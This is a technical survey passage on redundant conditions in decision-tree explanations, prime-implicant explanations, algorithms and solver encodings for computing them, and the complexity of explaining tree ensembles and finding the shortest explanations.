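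Much of the difference between the two learners may be due to tree depth. The 32.1% figure comes from shallow Interpretable AI trees, and Izza and colleagues report that a higher depth limit would usually have increased the share of redundant paths.

The averages also include some trees that nobody would use. The titanic data set had only 24 instances, and its ITI tree classified 20% of the test cases correctly. In the ITI trees for two other data sets, lupus and wpbc, every condition on every path was redundant. That can happen only if all the leaves have the same class, so that the tree makes the same prediction for every instance. This redundancy is trivial, but it raises the ITI average a little.

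The coverage figures should be treated with more caution because they give equal weight to every combination of feature values, however rare or implausible. In a data set about people, an 18-year-old widower with a doctorate counts as much as a 40-year-old married clerk. The share of real cases that follow redundant paths could therefore be higher or lower than the coverage. In the example with 20 sensors, redundant paths cover about half of the feature space, but only about 17% of actual cases would follow them, because most of the time no sensor detects a fault. Among cases where the machine shuts down, about 95% would follow them. So a coverage of 91% for the adult data does not mean that 91% of the people in it would get a redundant explanation.

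### Deep trees

The reductions look much larger in deep trees. Izza and colleagues picked six data sets for which ITI grew deep trees and reported three paths from each. The table shows one path from each of four data sets.

| Data set | Depth of tree | Tests on the path | Features in the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ann-thyroid | 48 | 40 | 5 or 6 |
| fars | 60 | 48 | 9 |
| kddcup | 29 | 27 | 12 or 13 |
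| adult | 17 | 16 | 8 |

These numbers overstate the redundancy because one of the two right-hand columns counts tests and the other counts features. A path can test the same numerical feature many times, for example whether its value is below 50, then below 30, then below 20, but an explanation counts each feature once. The adult data set has 12 features, so at least four of the 16 tests on its path must repeat a feature. Part of the drop from 40 to 5 or 6 on ann-thyroid may therefore come from merging repeated tests, which anybody could do by hand, and only the rest from dropping irrelevant features. For the same reason, the claim that redundant features can outnumber the needed ones by more than seven to one rests on an unfair comparison. The paper also does not explain how the three paths were chosen.

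A medical example avoids some of this difficulty because both numbers in it are counts of conditions. In their 2023 summary, Izza and colleagues examined a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease whose longest paths have 19 tests. They had only the printed figure, so they checked one path by hand and found that at least 10 of its 19 conditions were redundant. They report a similar degree of redundancy in the other trees from the same study.

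### Published examples and optimal trees

Trees used to teach the subject also contain redundancy. Izza and colleagues analysed 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and research papers, and every one had at least one redundant path. The share of redundant paths ranged from 11% to 80%. Russell and Norvig's textbook has a tree for deciding whether to wait for a table at a restaurant. If the restaurant is full and the customer isn't hungry, the decision is not to wait. If the customer is hungry, the next test is the type of food, and the decision at an Italian restaurant is also not to wait. Hunger is therefore redundant in the path for a hungry customer at a full Italian restaurant, because a customer who wasn't hungry would get the same decision.

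This survey is weaker evidence than it looks. It uses hand-picked examples, describes its list as non-exhaustive, and does not report how many trees were examined and left out. The trees are also tiny. Eight of the 24 have three leaves, and a two-class tree of that size with two different yes-or-no features must contain redundancy, because its root has a leaf on one side and a test on the other, the pattern that makes a condition redundant. The survey does establish that for decades the standard illustrations of interpretable models contained unnecessary conditions, apparently without anyone objecting.

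The results for "optimal sparse" trees matter more because people build these trees to be easy to understand. Programs such as OSDT and GOSDT search for the tree that best balances few errors against few leaves. Izza and colleagues checked four trees from these two programs that had appeared in earlier papers, and found that between 55% and 75% of their paths were redundant. These paths covered 37% to 48% of the feature space. Four trees are too few to estimate how common redundancy is among optimal trees, but they show that optimising for size does not remove it. The theorem about "x1 or x2 or ... or xm" explains why, since even the smallest tree for that function has a redundant path.

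One of the four trees classifies final positions in tic-tac-toe by which squares contain an x. For one position, the path has five conditions: x is absent from the centre, the top left and the bottom left, and present in the top right and the bottom right. The last two are enough to determine the prediction. Another tree predicts whether a released prisoner will reoffend, and predicts that a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes will do so. The path includes the absence of juvenile crimes, but this has no effect on the prediction. A reader who took the path as a list of reasons would think that a clean juvenile record had counted against the prisoner.

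### A measurement from 2025

Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, provide a newer measurement that includes scikit-learn, which the earlier experiments left out. They treated each path as a rule and distinguished two kinds of redundant condition. A condition is locally redundant if the rest of the path implies it, as "x > 5" implies "x > 0". It is globally redundant if the rest of the path does not imply it, but every input that breaks it and meets the other conditions still gets the same class from another path. The redundancy in the running tree is global.

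With a limit of one hour per tree, the analysis finished for 175 of 196 classification trees trained with scikit-learn at depth limits between three and nine. All 175 contained globally redundant conditions, which made up 33% of their conditions on average. Of 177 Interpretable AI trees, 135 contained such conditions, which made up an average of 10% of the conditions in those trees. The 10% average fits the earlier experiments. If about a third of the paths are redundant, and about a quarter of the conditions on those paths are unnecessary, roughly 8% of all conditions are redundant.

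This study avoids two weaknesses of the older one by excluding trees that do worse than random guessing and by not relying on the size of the feature space. However, Siala and colleagues repeated each training run four times with different random choices, so the 196 trees come from far fewer data sets. Their definition also considers one condition at a time, and two conditions that are each redundant alone may not be redundant together. The 33% could therefore be higher than the share that one could remove.

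Siala and colleagues suggest that optimal trees tend to have less redundancy, since the Interpretable AI trees had less than those from scikit-learn. But the Interpretable AI trees were also smaller, averaging 17 paths against 35, so the comparison does not separate the effect of optimisation from that of size.

Regression trees, which predict a number instead of a class, rarely contained globally redundant conditions. None of the 20 scikit-learn regression trees that finished had one, and only 2 of the 28 from Interpretable AI did. A condition can be globally redundant only if at least two leaves make the same prediction, and two leaves of a regression tree rarely predict exactly the same number. Among classification trees, those with more outcomes also tended to have less redundancy. This supports the explanation based on the tree's shape, that a condition becomes unnecessary when the branch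 not taken leads to the same result.

### Are trees interpretable as they stand?

These findings have led to a dispute about whether decision trees are interpretable. In the abstract of the 2022 paper, Izza and colleagues write that trees "ought not be deemed interpretable", but only "as long as" interpretability means that explanations are succinct. In their 2023 summary, they more bluntly call the belief that trees are interpretable a misconception and say their work disproved it.

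The evidence supports the conditional version. Nearly every classification tree that has been checked has paths with unnecessary conditions. None of these experiments involved people, so they do not show whether people can understand trees or prefer shorter explanations. The loss is also modest in shallow trees. A path of six conditions, one of them unnecessary, is still a true and sufficient explanation of the prediction.

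Many supporters of trees also call them interpretable because a person can inspect the whole model and check each step. McTavish and colleagues, who include Cynthia Rudin, a leading advocate of interpretable models, attribute the popularity of trees to their "clearly structured reasoning process". They accept that paths contain redundant conditions and treat this as a defect to repair by rewriting the tree as a short logical formula. They argue that the result remains interpretable because a person can still read the formula for the entire model.

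Redundancy matters most because it can hide what a model is doing. Izza and colleagues describe a published tree for diagnosing the most severe form of meningitis without invasive tests. One path to a positive diagnosis has five conditions: the patient is over five years old, has no petechiae (small spots caused by bleeding under the skin), no stiff neck and no vomiting, and has the value 0 for a feature called Zone. The age and zone alone guarantee the diagnosis, but someone reading the full path could think the tree had taken the symptoms into account. The tree diagnoses the disease in every patient over five from that zone, whatever their symptoms, which suggests that something is wrong with it.

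One can find the fault in this example by inspecting the tree, which is an advantage over a neural network, where finding it would be much harder. But a doctor who sees only the path for one patient would have no reason to suspect a fault. She would have to examine the other branches and work out that none of them leads to a different diagnosis for a patient of that age and zone. Izza and colleagues similarly conclude that trees can be called interpretable because a program can compute rigorous explanations from them efficiently, not because their paths are already succinct.

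## Computing a prime-implicant explanation from a tree

Fixed feature values guarantee a tree's prediction if they break at least one condition on every path to another class, as "short" and "known author" did in the message tree. Izza and colleagues base their algorithms for trees on this observation.

Call a path opposing if its leaf has a class other than the predicted one. The instance breaks at least one condition on every opposing path, since otherwise it would end up at that leaf. The features on which it breaks a condition form the path's conflict set. The running tree predicts class 1 for (1,0,1,1), so the opposing paths are the four that lead to class 0:

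| Opposing path | Conditions | Conflict set |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | x1 = 0, x3 = 0 | {x1, x3} |
| Q2 | x1 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 0 | {x1, x4} |
| Q3 | x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 0 | {x3} |
| Q4 | x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 0 | {x4} |

A set of features is sufficient exactly when it includes at least one feature from every conflict set. If a set S does, any input with the instance's values on S breaks a condition on every opposing path, so it must follow a path to the predicted class. If S has no feature from the conflict set of some path Q, the instance meets all of Q's conditions on the features in S. An input that has those values on S, and values that meet Q's conditions on the remaining features, follows Q and gets another class, so S is not sufficient. This second step relies on the usual assumption that no path contradicts itself, and also assumes that every combination of feature values can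 occur.

A hitting set is a set that shares at least one element with every set in a collection. The prime-implicant explanations of a prediction are therefore the hitting sets of its conflict sets that stop being hitting sets if any feature is removed. In the example, the conflict sets of Q3 and Q4 have one feature each, so every sufficient set must include both x3 and x4. The conflict sets of Q1 and Q2 each contain at least one of these features, so {x3, x4} is the only prime-implicant explanation.

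The same reasoning works with more than two classes. *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2021) uses a tree that predicts whether a customer will buy a laptop, a tablet or nothing. One customer is over forty and a student, with a low income and a poor credit rating. Her path tests whether she is a student, then her credit rating and then her age, and ends in "tablet". Five of the tree's eight leaves have another class. Only her age rules out one of the paths to those leaves, and only her credit rating rules out another, so the explanation needs both features. Each of the other three paths is also ruled out by her age or credit rating, so these two features are enough and her being a student is irrelevant.

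That tree also has a path that tests age twice, first for "under forty" and then for "in the thirties". When a path tests a feature more than once, one has to combine the conditions on that feature before looking for a conflict. A customer aged 25 meets the first condition but not the second, so age belongs in the conflict set.

### The removal algorithm

A program could list all the conflict sets and then look for a hitting set, but the list can be much larger than the tree. The chain-shaped tree for "x1 or x2 or ... or xm" has 2,001 nodes when m is 1,000, while its paths have 501,500 conditions in total. Izza and colleagues avoid the list by searching the tree itself. Their method starts with every feature fixed at the instance's value and tries to free the features one by one:

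```
explain(tree, v):
    c = the tree's prediction for v
    fixed = the set of all features
    for each feature i:
        remove i from fixed
        if finds_other_class(root of tree, fixed, v, c):
            put i back into fixed
    return fixed

finds_other_class(node, fixed, v, c):
    if node is a leaf:
        return true if its class is not c, otherwise false
    i = the feature tested at node
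    for each branch from node:
        if i is not in fixed, or v[i] meets the branch's condition:
            if finds_other_class(end of branch, fixed, v, c):
                return true
    return false
```

The search follows only the branch the instance would take at a node that tests a fixed feature, and every branch at a node that tests a free one. If it reaches a leaf of another class, some choice of values for the free features changes the prediction, so the program must return the feature it has just freed to the fixed set.

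For (1,0,1,1), taking the features in numerical order, the program does the following:

| Feature freed | Features still fixed | Leaves of class 0 within reach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x2, x3, x4 | none | x1 stays free |
| x2 | x3, x4 | none | x2 stays free |
| x3 | x4 | those of Q1 and Q3 | x3 goes back |
| x4 | x3 | those of Q2 and Q4 | x4 goes back |

The result is {x3, x4}. In practice the search stops at the first leaf of class 0 it finds, since one is enough.

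The fixed features always form a sufficient set, because every feature is fixed at the start and the program undoes any removal that would make the set insufficient. One pass is enough to ensure that no feature in the final set is superfluous. The program keeps a feature such as x3 only if the other features fixed at that point are insufficient without it. It may free some of those features later, but by monotonicity the remaining ones are still insufficient without x3.

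Only one route leads to each node of a tree, so a search visits each node at most once. The program runs one search per feature, so its running time is proportional to the size of the tree times the number of features. For a tree with 1,000 nodes and 50 yes-or-no features, that is at most 50,000 visits, while checking the prediction on every possible input would take about 10¹⁵ evaluations. In their first paper, Izza and colleagues gave a looser bound, the square of the tree's size. This bound also holds because the program needs no search to free a feature that the tree never tests, and a tree cannot test more features than it has nodes, so the number of searches need not exceed the number of nodes.

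Checking only whether a path is redundant takes even less computation. The program frees each of the path's features in turn, restoring it before freeing the next. While a feature is free, an input can leave the path only at a node that tests that feature, so the program searches only the side branches at those nodes. Side branches at different nodes never overlap, so all the searches together visit each node at most once. This shortcut does not work for computing an explanation, because features freed earlier stay free and the program may have to search the same side branch again.

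When a prediction has several explanations, the order in which the program tries the features determines which explanation it finds. For (1,1,1,1), freeing x1 or x2 first leads to {x3, x4}, while freeing x3 or x4 first leads to {x1, x2}. A user who would rather not see a certain feature can put it first, and the program will keep it only if the other features cannot guarantee the prediction.

### Explanations from the path and from the whole instance

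The program can also start with only the features on the instance's path fixed, since these already guarantee the prediction. This produces a path-restricted explanation. If the program starts with all the features fixed, the explanation is unrestricted and may include features that the path never tests.

The instance (1,1,1,1) follows P3, which tests only x1 and x2, so its only path-restricted explanation is {x1, x2}. The unrestricted explanations also include {x3, x4}. Similarly, the message tree predicts "skips" for a long message after testing only its length, so the path-restricted explanation is the length. If the message is also a follow-up from an unknown author, those two facts guarantee "skips" whatever its length.

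Path-restricted explanations are prime-implicant explanations, because the program still checks them against every possible input. However, the restriction can make the program miss other explanations, including the shortest one. Suppose a tree for "(x1 and x2) or x3" tests x1 first, then x2 if x1 is 1, and tests x3 only if x1 or x2 is 0. The instance (1,1,1) reaches a leaf after the tests on x1 and x2, and neither is redundant, so the path-restricted explanation is x1 = 1 and x2 = 1. The shorter explanation x3 = 1 also guarantees class 1, but the program misses it because x3 is not on the path.

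Izza and colleagues consider only the path-restricted explanation relevant to the question of which path conditions are needed for the prediction. In the message example, they find the second explanation understandable but irrelevant. Their view is reasonable for someone who is reading the tree and wants to cross out unnecessary tests. Restricting explanations to the path is also practical because all inputs that reach a leaf meet the same path conditions, so a program can shorten each path once and store the result.

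Someone who only wants to know what guarantees the decision should not accept the restriction, because it makes explanations depend on which equivalent tree is used. Unrestricted explanations avoid this dependence. If an equivalent tree tested x3 and x4 first, the only path-restricted explanation for (1,1,1,1) would be {x3, x4}, and {x1, x2} would no longer qualify.

### Two encodings for solvers

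Instead of writing a search, one can state the problem as a set of logical rules and give it to a general solver. Izza and colleagues do this with Horn clauses, which are rules of the form "if A and B, then C" or "A and B cannot both be true", with any number of conditions. Their encoding has one variable for each feature, which is true if the feature is free, and one for each node. They describe the node variables in terms of blocked paths, but it is simpler to think of a node variable as true if the node is within reach. The rules are then:

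1. The root is within reach.
2. If a node is within reach, so is the next node on the branch that the instance would take.
3. If a node is within reach and its feature is free, the nodes at the ends of its other branches are within reach too.
4. No leaf of another class is within reach.

The solver searches for a set of free features that satisfies these rules and cannot be enlarged without breaking one. The features that remain fixed form a prime-implicant explanation. For (1,0,1,1), x3 cannot be free. The root is reachable, and x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 lead from it to a test on x3. If x3 were free, the third rule would make the leaf of Q3 reachable, which would violate the fourth rule.

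The encoding needs about one rule per branch, so it stays as small as the tree. Solvers can check a set of Horn clauses in linear time, which keeps the whole task polynomial. For a single explanation, the encoding offers little that the removal algorithm lacks. Its main benefit is that users can extend it. Izza and colleagues note that users can add rules that exclude impossible inputs, and that the task remains polynomial if those rules are also Horn clauses. An optimising solver can also use the encoding to look for a shortest explanation, although that can take far longer.

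*Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (Takemura, Otani and Inoue, 2026) uses a more expressive language. In answer set programming, one describes what counts as a solution, and the solver returns the combinations of facts that fit the description. The paper's program for a single tree has about ten lines. It lets the solver free any of the instance's conditions, derives which leaves are then reachable, and rejects the choice if those leaves have different classes. Another line makes the solver free as many conditions as it can.

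The worked example is a tree that first tests whether x1 is at most 2. If it is, the tree then tests whether x2 is at most 3; if not, it tests whether x3 is at most 1. For either second test, "yes" leads to class 1 and "no" to class 0. For the instance with x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and x3 = 2, the solver drops the condition on x3. The resulting explanation is "x1 is at most 2 and x2 is at most 3", which is also the instance's path through the tree.

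Takemura and colleagues claim flexibility and enumeration as the advantages of this approach. A user can express a preference by adding a line, and the solver can list every explanation in a single run. They tested it on 20 data sets, with up to 100 instances from each and a limit of 100 seconds per instance. On single trees it always finished, whether finding one explanation or all of them. PyXAI, an existing tool based on solvers for Boolean formulas, did too, so the choice between them for single trees is a matter of convenience.

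### Run times

In their 2020 experiments on an ordinary laptop, Izza and colleagues compared the time needed to remove redundancy from a tree with the time needed to train it.

| Learner | Average training time | Average time to remove redundancy | Longest time to remove redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable AI | 70 s | 0.06 s | 0.4 s |
| ITI | 0.1 s | 0.29 s | 5.4 s |

For Interpretable AI, removing the redundancy added less than a thousandth to the training time. For ITI, it took almost three times as long as training, partly because ITI trains so quickly and partly because its trees are deeper and test the same feature repeatedly. The 2022 paper calls the extra time negligible in general. The 2020 paper's conclusion more accurately describes it as "either negligible or comparable to tree learning times". Even 5.4 seconds for a whole tree is unlikely to be a problem in practice.

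Computing a single explanation is much faster. In the 2022 paper, path-restricted explanations for the Interpretable AI trees took at most 0.003 seconds on average on every data set listed. The slowest case was a 4,857-node tree that ITI had grown for the letter-recognition data, where an explanation took 0.052 seconds on average with the tree search and 0.110 seconds with the Horn encoding.

The Horn encoding was faster on 44 of 62 Interpretable AI trees and 41 of 62 ITI trees. It was three times as fast on the spambase data, which has 57 features and a fairly small ITI tree. The tree search was faster on the largest trees. This pattern is plausible, since the tree search starts again for every feature, but one program was written in Perl and the other in Python, so their running times are not strictly comparable. Izza and colleagues suggest running both and stopping when either finishes.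 They also tried a general solver for Boolean formulas, mainly to check their results, and it was usually at least ten times slower. Such a solver becomes necessary when a classifier has more than one tree.

### Why forests and boosted trees are harder

The trees in a random forest vote on the class. In a boosted model with two classes, such as one built with the XGBoost library, the leaf reached in each tree contributes a number, and the sign of the total determines the class. Checking whether a set of features guarantees a prediction is easy for one tree because following any path to a leaf of another class changes the prediction, so a program can check those paths separately. A forest's prediction changes only if a single input sends a majority of the trees to leaves of another class, so the program has to consider combinations of paths.

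A forest of three small trees shows the difference. The first votes 1 if x1 = 1, the second votes 1 if x1 = 0, and the third votes 1 if x2 = 1. The first two always cast opposite votes, so the forest's prediction is the value of x2, and {x2} is sufficient for the instance (1,1). A program that checks this by fixing x2 = 1 and searching each tree separately finds that the first and second trees can each vote 0, which would be a majority. But the first votes 0 only when x1 = 0 and the second only when x1 = 1, so no input produces both votes.

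With a few trees, a program can try every combination of paths. Three trees with 20 leaves each have 8,000 combinations, but 100 such trees have about 10¹³⁰. A cleverer method could avoid trying them all, but there is strong evidence that no method is fast in every case. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues prove in *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* that checking sufficiency for a random forest is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as checking that a Boolean formula is true for every input. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for that problem, and most researchers expect that none exists.

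Turning a formula into a forest shows the connection. Given an "or" of k conjunctions, we build a small tree for each conjunction that votes 1 if the conjunction is true and 0 otherwise, then add k − 1 trees that always vote 1. The forest has 2k − 1 trees, so class 1 needs k votes. The constant trees supply k − 1 of these, so the forest predicts 1 exactly when at least one conjunction is true. The prediction 1 is therefore guaranteed with no features fixed exactly when the formula is always true.

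Each conjunction in this construction can be limited to three conditions without making the problem easier, so the trees can be tiny. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) prove that explaining an ensemble remains hard even if its trees have a constant size. Their results cover simple majorities and weighted votes, and so include boosted trees. Keeping the number of trees small, however, makes the task polynomial. For explanations that are easy to compute, a few large trees are therefore better than the many small ones that boosting usually produces.

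These results concern the worst case, and solvers can often find explanations for real forests. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) reports that the methods that handle the most trees add a variable for each tree's vote, require that enough votes agree, and pass the resulting formula to a solver. Takemura and colleagues tested PyXAI and their own programs on ensembles of 100 trees of depth at most six. The table shows how often each found one explanation within 100 seconds.

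| Model | Type of explanation | PyXAI | Answer set programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | prime-implicant | 100% | 100% |
| Random forest | prime-implicant | 100% | 57.7% |
| Random forest | majority | 100% | 98.7% |
| XGBoost | tree-specific | 100% | 20.8% |

The low figures in the last column reflect the limits of one approach, since PyXAI completed every case. But the last two rows are for substitute explanations that avoid the hard part of the problem. A majority explanation, which Audemard and colleagues call a majoritary reason, must guarantee the vote of each tree in some majority. A program can check this tree by tree, and removing features one at a time takes time at most proportional to the size of the forest times the number of features. A tree-specific explanation for a boosted model must guarantee that the sum of the worst results each tree could give separately still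 has the right sign.

Both substitutes guarantee the prediction, but they may include superfluous features because they don't account for whether the trees' worst cases can occur together. In the forest of three trees, the only majority explanation for (1,1) is {x1, x2}, although x2 alone is enough. Audemard and colleagues prove that the number of superfluous features can be arbitrarily large. In their experiments, however, the majority explanations were usually slightly shorter than the prime-implicant explanations the solver found. This is possible because, although every majority explanation contains a prime-implicant explanation, the solver may return a different, longer one.

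Ji and Darwiche avoid the extra variables by compiling the forest into a circuit of "and" and "or" gates for each class, then converting the circuits into decision graphs. From these graphs they can compute the complete reason for any decision in time linear in the size of the graphs, and then list all the decision's prime-implicant explanations. The initial compilation takes more computation than a single solver query, so the method makes most sense for somebody who needs many explanations from the same forest.

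## Finding the shortest explanation, and whether shorter is better

The removal algorithm stops when it cannot remove another feature, but this does not mean that it has found the shortest explanation. A different set might guarantee the same prediction with fewer features. Audemard and colleagues illustrate this with a tree that separates Cattleya orchids from other orchids by four yes-or-no features: fragrant flowers (x1), one or two leaves (x2), large flowers (x3) and sympodial growth (x4), in which the plant spreads sideways by sending out new shoots. The tree computes the function

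x4 and (x1 or (x2 and x3)).

For a plant with all four features, the tree tests all four and predicts Cattleya. This prediction has two prime-implicant explanations, {x1, x4} and {x2, x3, x4}. Neither contains a superfluous feature, but {x1, x4} is the shortest. If the algorithm frees x1 first, it must keep the other three features and returns the longer explanation. If it frees x2 first, it can also free x3 and returns the shorter one. Trying the features in a random order gives the longer explanation a third of the time.

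The difference in length can be much larger. If we replace "x2 and x3" with a conjunction of 20 features, the two explanations have 2 and 21 features. A random order would produce the longer one in only 1 of 21 runs on average, but a program that always starts with x1 would return it every time.

### Why the shortest explanation is hard to find

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) ask whether, given a model, an instance and a number k, there is a sufficient set with at most k features. They proved that this problem is NP-complete for decision trees. A program can quickly check a proposed set, but there is probably no polynomial-time method that always finds one if it exists.

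The difficulty comes from hitting sets. Suppose several committees share members, and somebody wants to invite as few people as possible while including at least one member of every committee. This is the hitting-set problem, which is NP-hard. Any problem of this kind can be turned into a problem about explaining a tree's prediction:

1. Create one feature for each person. Describe each committee by an input that has the value 1 for its members and 0 for everybody else.
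2. Build a tree that predicts class 0 for exactly these inputs and class 1 for all others, testing every feature on each path to class 0. For 100 committees and 50 people, this takes at most 5,000 tests.
3. Choose the instance in which every feature is 0. The tree predicts class 1, since no committee is empty.
4. Compare the instance with the path for one committee. It breaks the conditions on that committee's members and meets all the others, so the conflict set is the committee itself.

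A sufficient set must include a feature from every conflict set, so in this construction it must include a member of every set in the hitting-set problem. A shortest explanation is therefore a smallest hitting set. For example, if the sets are {x1, x2}, {x1, x3} and {x1, x4}, the prime-implicant explanations are {x1} and {x2, x3, x4}. A fast method for finding shortest explanations would also solve every hitting-set problem quickly.

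Barceló and colleagues use results like this to compare how interpretable different kinds of model are. Finding a shortest explanation takes only polynomial time for a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. For neural networks, the problem is believed to be even harder than for trees. By this measure, linear classifiers are more interpretable than trees. But the order reverses if the task is to fix some features and count how many of the matching inputs get class 1, which is easy for a tree and intractable for a linear classifier. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computational difficulty is the right definition of interpretability, and an explanation that takes a program a long time to find may still be easy to read.

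### How close a fast method can get

A simple way to approximate the shortest explanation is to pick the feature that occurs in the most conflict sets, set those sets aside, and repeat until none are left. For the orchid, this picks x4 and then x1, which gives the shortest explanation. The standard analysis of this method for hitting sets shows that the result is at most 1 + ln L times as long as the shortest, where L is the number of paths to other classes. With 1,000 such paths, the result is at most about eight times as long. This guarantee is weak, but no polynomial-time method can guarantee much better in general unless NP-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time.

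The situation is much worse for probabilistic explanations, which make the prediction hold for at least a stated share of the matching inputs instead of all of them. Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, considered trees with n yes-or-no features and any small positive number ε. He proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can always distinguish between these two cases:

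- Some set of at most n^ε features makes the prediction hold with probability at least 1 − ε.
- No set of fewer than n − n^ε features makes it hold with probability even ε.

For example, if n is 10,000 and ε is 1/4, ten features are enough for a probability of 75% in the first case, while in the second even a probability of 25% takes at least 9,990. The result assumes that no algorithm for Boolean satisfiability runs in close to polynomial time, which is slightly stronger than the usual assumption that none runs in polynomial time.

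Part of the proof shows how the gap becomes so large. Kozachinskiy takes a tree and adds many extra features, so that the new tree predicts class 1 if the old one does or if all the extra features are 1. In the instance to be explained, every feature is 1. The old tree's features may provide a short explanation, but deciding whether they do is a hard problem. If they don't, the explanation has to rely on the extra features. Each one left free halves the probability that they are all 1, so the explanation must fix nearly all of them.

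For explanations that guarantee the prediction, picking the most frequent feature always gets within a logarithmic factor of the shortest length, so this argument does not carry over to them. Accepting less than certainty can make explanations much shorter, but it also makes the shortest one harder to find, or even to approximate.

### Trees for which the problem is easy

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many trees are easier. If the shortest explanation has only a few features, a program can try every small set of features. With 50 features, there are 19,600 sets of three but about 10 billion sets of ten. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) gives strong evidence that the exponent in the running time has to increase with the size of the explanation.

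They also prove that the problem becomes manageable if one of the two classes has few leaves, however many the other has. This is easiest to see when the tree did not predict the class with few leaves. If only L paths lead to that class, there are only L conflict sets. Each feature in a prime-implicant explanation must be the only one in the explanation that hits some conflict set, or it would be superfluous, so the explanation has at most L features. Features that occur in exactly the same conflict sets are interchangeable, so a program only has to consider one of each kind.

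Shallow trees are easy for a similar reason. Ordyniak, Paesani and Szeider (2023), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Finding Concise Local Explanations*, study explanations of a black-box model that must separate the instance from every recorded example of another class. Such an explanation is not guaranteed to hold for inputs outside the records, but finding a short one is again a hitting-set problem. One of their methods picks a conflict set that contains none of the features chosen so far and tries adding each of its features in turn. This also works for trees, where a conflict set has at most as many features as its path has tests. If the tree has at most six tests per path and the shortest explanation has four features, the method tries at most 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations.

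It also matters whether features repeat across the tree. Suppose none does. For each test on the instance's path, the explanation can either fix the tested feature or leave it free and ensure that the branch not taken also gives the predicted class. Unless that branch already leads only to the predicted class, this requires fixing at least one feature there, which does not help anywhere else. Fixing the tested feature is therefore never worse. So dropping each path condition whose other branch leads only to the predicted class gives a shortest explanation. In the message tree, this removes the condition on the thread for a short follow-up from a known author, because a new thread also leads straight to "reads".

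A shorter explanation than this is possible only if some features recur in different branches, as x3 and x4 do in the running tree. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that a shortest explanation can still be found in polynomial time if there is a fixed limit on how many features each subtree shares with the rest of the tree.

### Stating the problem for a solver

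For other trees, Audemard and colleagues use a solver for partial MaxSAT. In this kind of problem, some logical conditions are hard, meaning that the solution must satisfy them, while others are soft, and the solver satisfies as many of those as it can. Let fᵢ be true if the explanation fixes feature i. The formulation, put in terms of conflict sets, is then:

- Hard conditions: for each conflict set, fᵢ is true for at least one feature i in the set.
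- Soft conditions: for each feature i, fᵢ is false.

The hard conditions make the explanation sufficient. The soft ones make the solver leave as many features free as possible, so the solution is a shortest explanation. For the orchid with all four features, the hard conditions reduce to three:

(f1 or f2) and (f1 or f3) and f4.

Fixing x1 and x4 satisfies all three and leaves two features free. Fixing x2, x3 and x4 also satisfies them but leaves only one free, so the solver returns {x1, x4}. The formulation is no larger than the tree's list of paths. Solving it can take exponential time in the worst case, but modern solvers handle many large problems of this kind.

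Researchers have also tried to build general query languages for explanations, so that users can describe the kind of explanation they want without writing an algorithm. One such language, FOIL, has two basic relations. One holds if the model assigns an input to class 1, and the other if one partial description of an input is contained in another. These relations are enough to define a prime-implicant explanation, but Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) prove in *EXPLAINER* that no FOIL query can define a shortest explanation, even if the models are all decision trees.

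The proof by Arenas and colleagues uses longer versions of the running tree's function. The features form two blocks, and the class is 1 if every feature in at least one block is 1. When all the features are 1, each block is a prime-implicant explanation. If the blocks are equally long, both are shortest explanations, but if the second block has one more feature, only the first is. A query for shortest explanations must therefore give different answers in these two cases. But for any fixed FOIL query, the blocks can be made so long that the extra feature does not change the answer.

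They therefore add a relation that compares how many features two partial descriptions contain, and limit how queries can be combined. In the resulting language, ExplAIner, checking whether a given set is a shortest explanation takes a fixed number of calls to a solver for Boolean formulas. Finding one takes polynomially many calls. For example, a program can check whether an explanation with at most k features exists, and halve the range of possible values of k after each check. With 1,000 features, about ten checks are enough to determine the shortest length. The hard part is confined to the solver calls, each of which can still take a long time, but engineers have spent decades improving these solvers.

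### How much length the quick method adds in practice

Audemard and colleagues compared the two approaches on 90 public data sets. They trained ten trees per data set with scikit-learn, without limiting their depth, and explained up to 100 test instances for each tree. For each instance, they ran the removal algorithm on the path conditions and used the MaxSAT formulation to find a shortest explanation. They published detailed results for 12 of the larger data sets, six of which appear here.

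| Data set | Average nodes per tree | Median length, removal algorithm | Median length, shortest explanation | Maximum length, both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recidivism | 13,829 | 14 | 13 | 22 |
| adult | 12,934 | 16 | 16 | 36 |
| contraceptive | 1,252 | 11 | 11 | 20 |
| compas | 1,230 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| farm-ads | 545 | 20 | 20 | 99 |
| mnist49 | 540 | 22 | 22 | 30 |

The two methods had the same median on 11 of the 12 data sets and differed by one on recidivism. Their maximums were the same on all 12. This is a good result for the removal algorithm, especially since it started from the path and so could not use any features outside it. The two explanations could still differ in length for individual instances, but Audemard and colleagues also report that the removal algorithm often found a shortest explanation.

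One likely reason is that many features occur in every explanation of an instance. On farm-ads, the median number of such features was 16 and the median length of an explanation was 20, which leaves little room for one explanation to be shorter than another. On recidivism, where the medians differed, only 6 features occurred in every explanation.

Finding the shortest explanations was also usually fast. Even the median time to list all of them for an instance exceeded one second on only two data sets, adult and bank marketing. These medians exclude the few instances for which the program reached its limit of 10,000 explanations. So there is little practical reason to avoid the exact method for a single tree, but it also offers little advantage over the removal algorithm.

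Even the shortest explanations were often long. On 11 of the 12 data sets, their median length was at least 11 conditions, and one instance in farm-ads needed 99. A person could merge some of these conditions where they concern the same numerical feature. The trees were also very large. The recidivism trees averaged almost 14,000 nodes, yet classified only 63% of the test cases correctly. Using a smaller tree would probably shorten the explanations more than improving the search for the shortest one.

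### Do people understand shorter explanations better?

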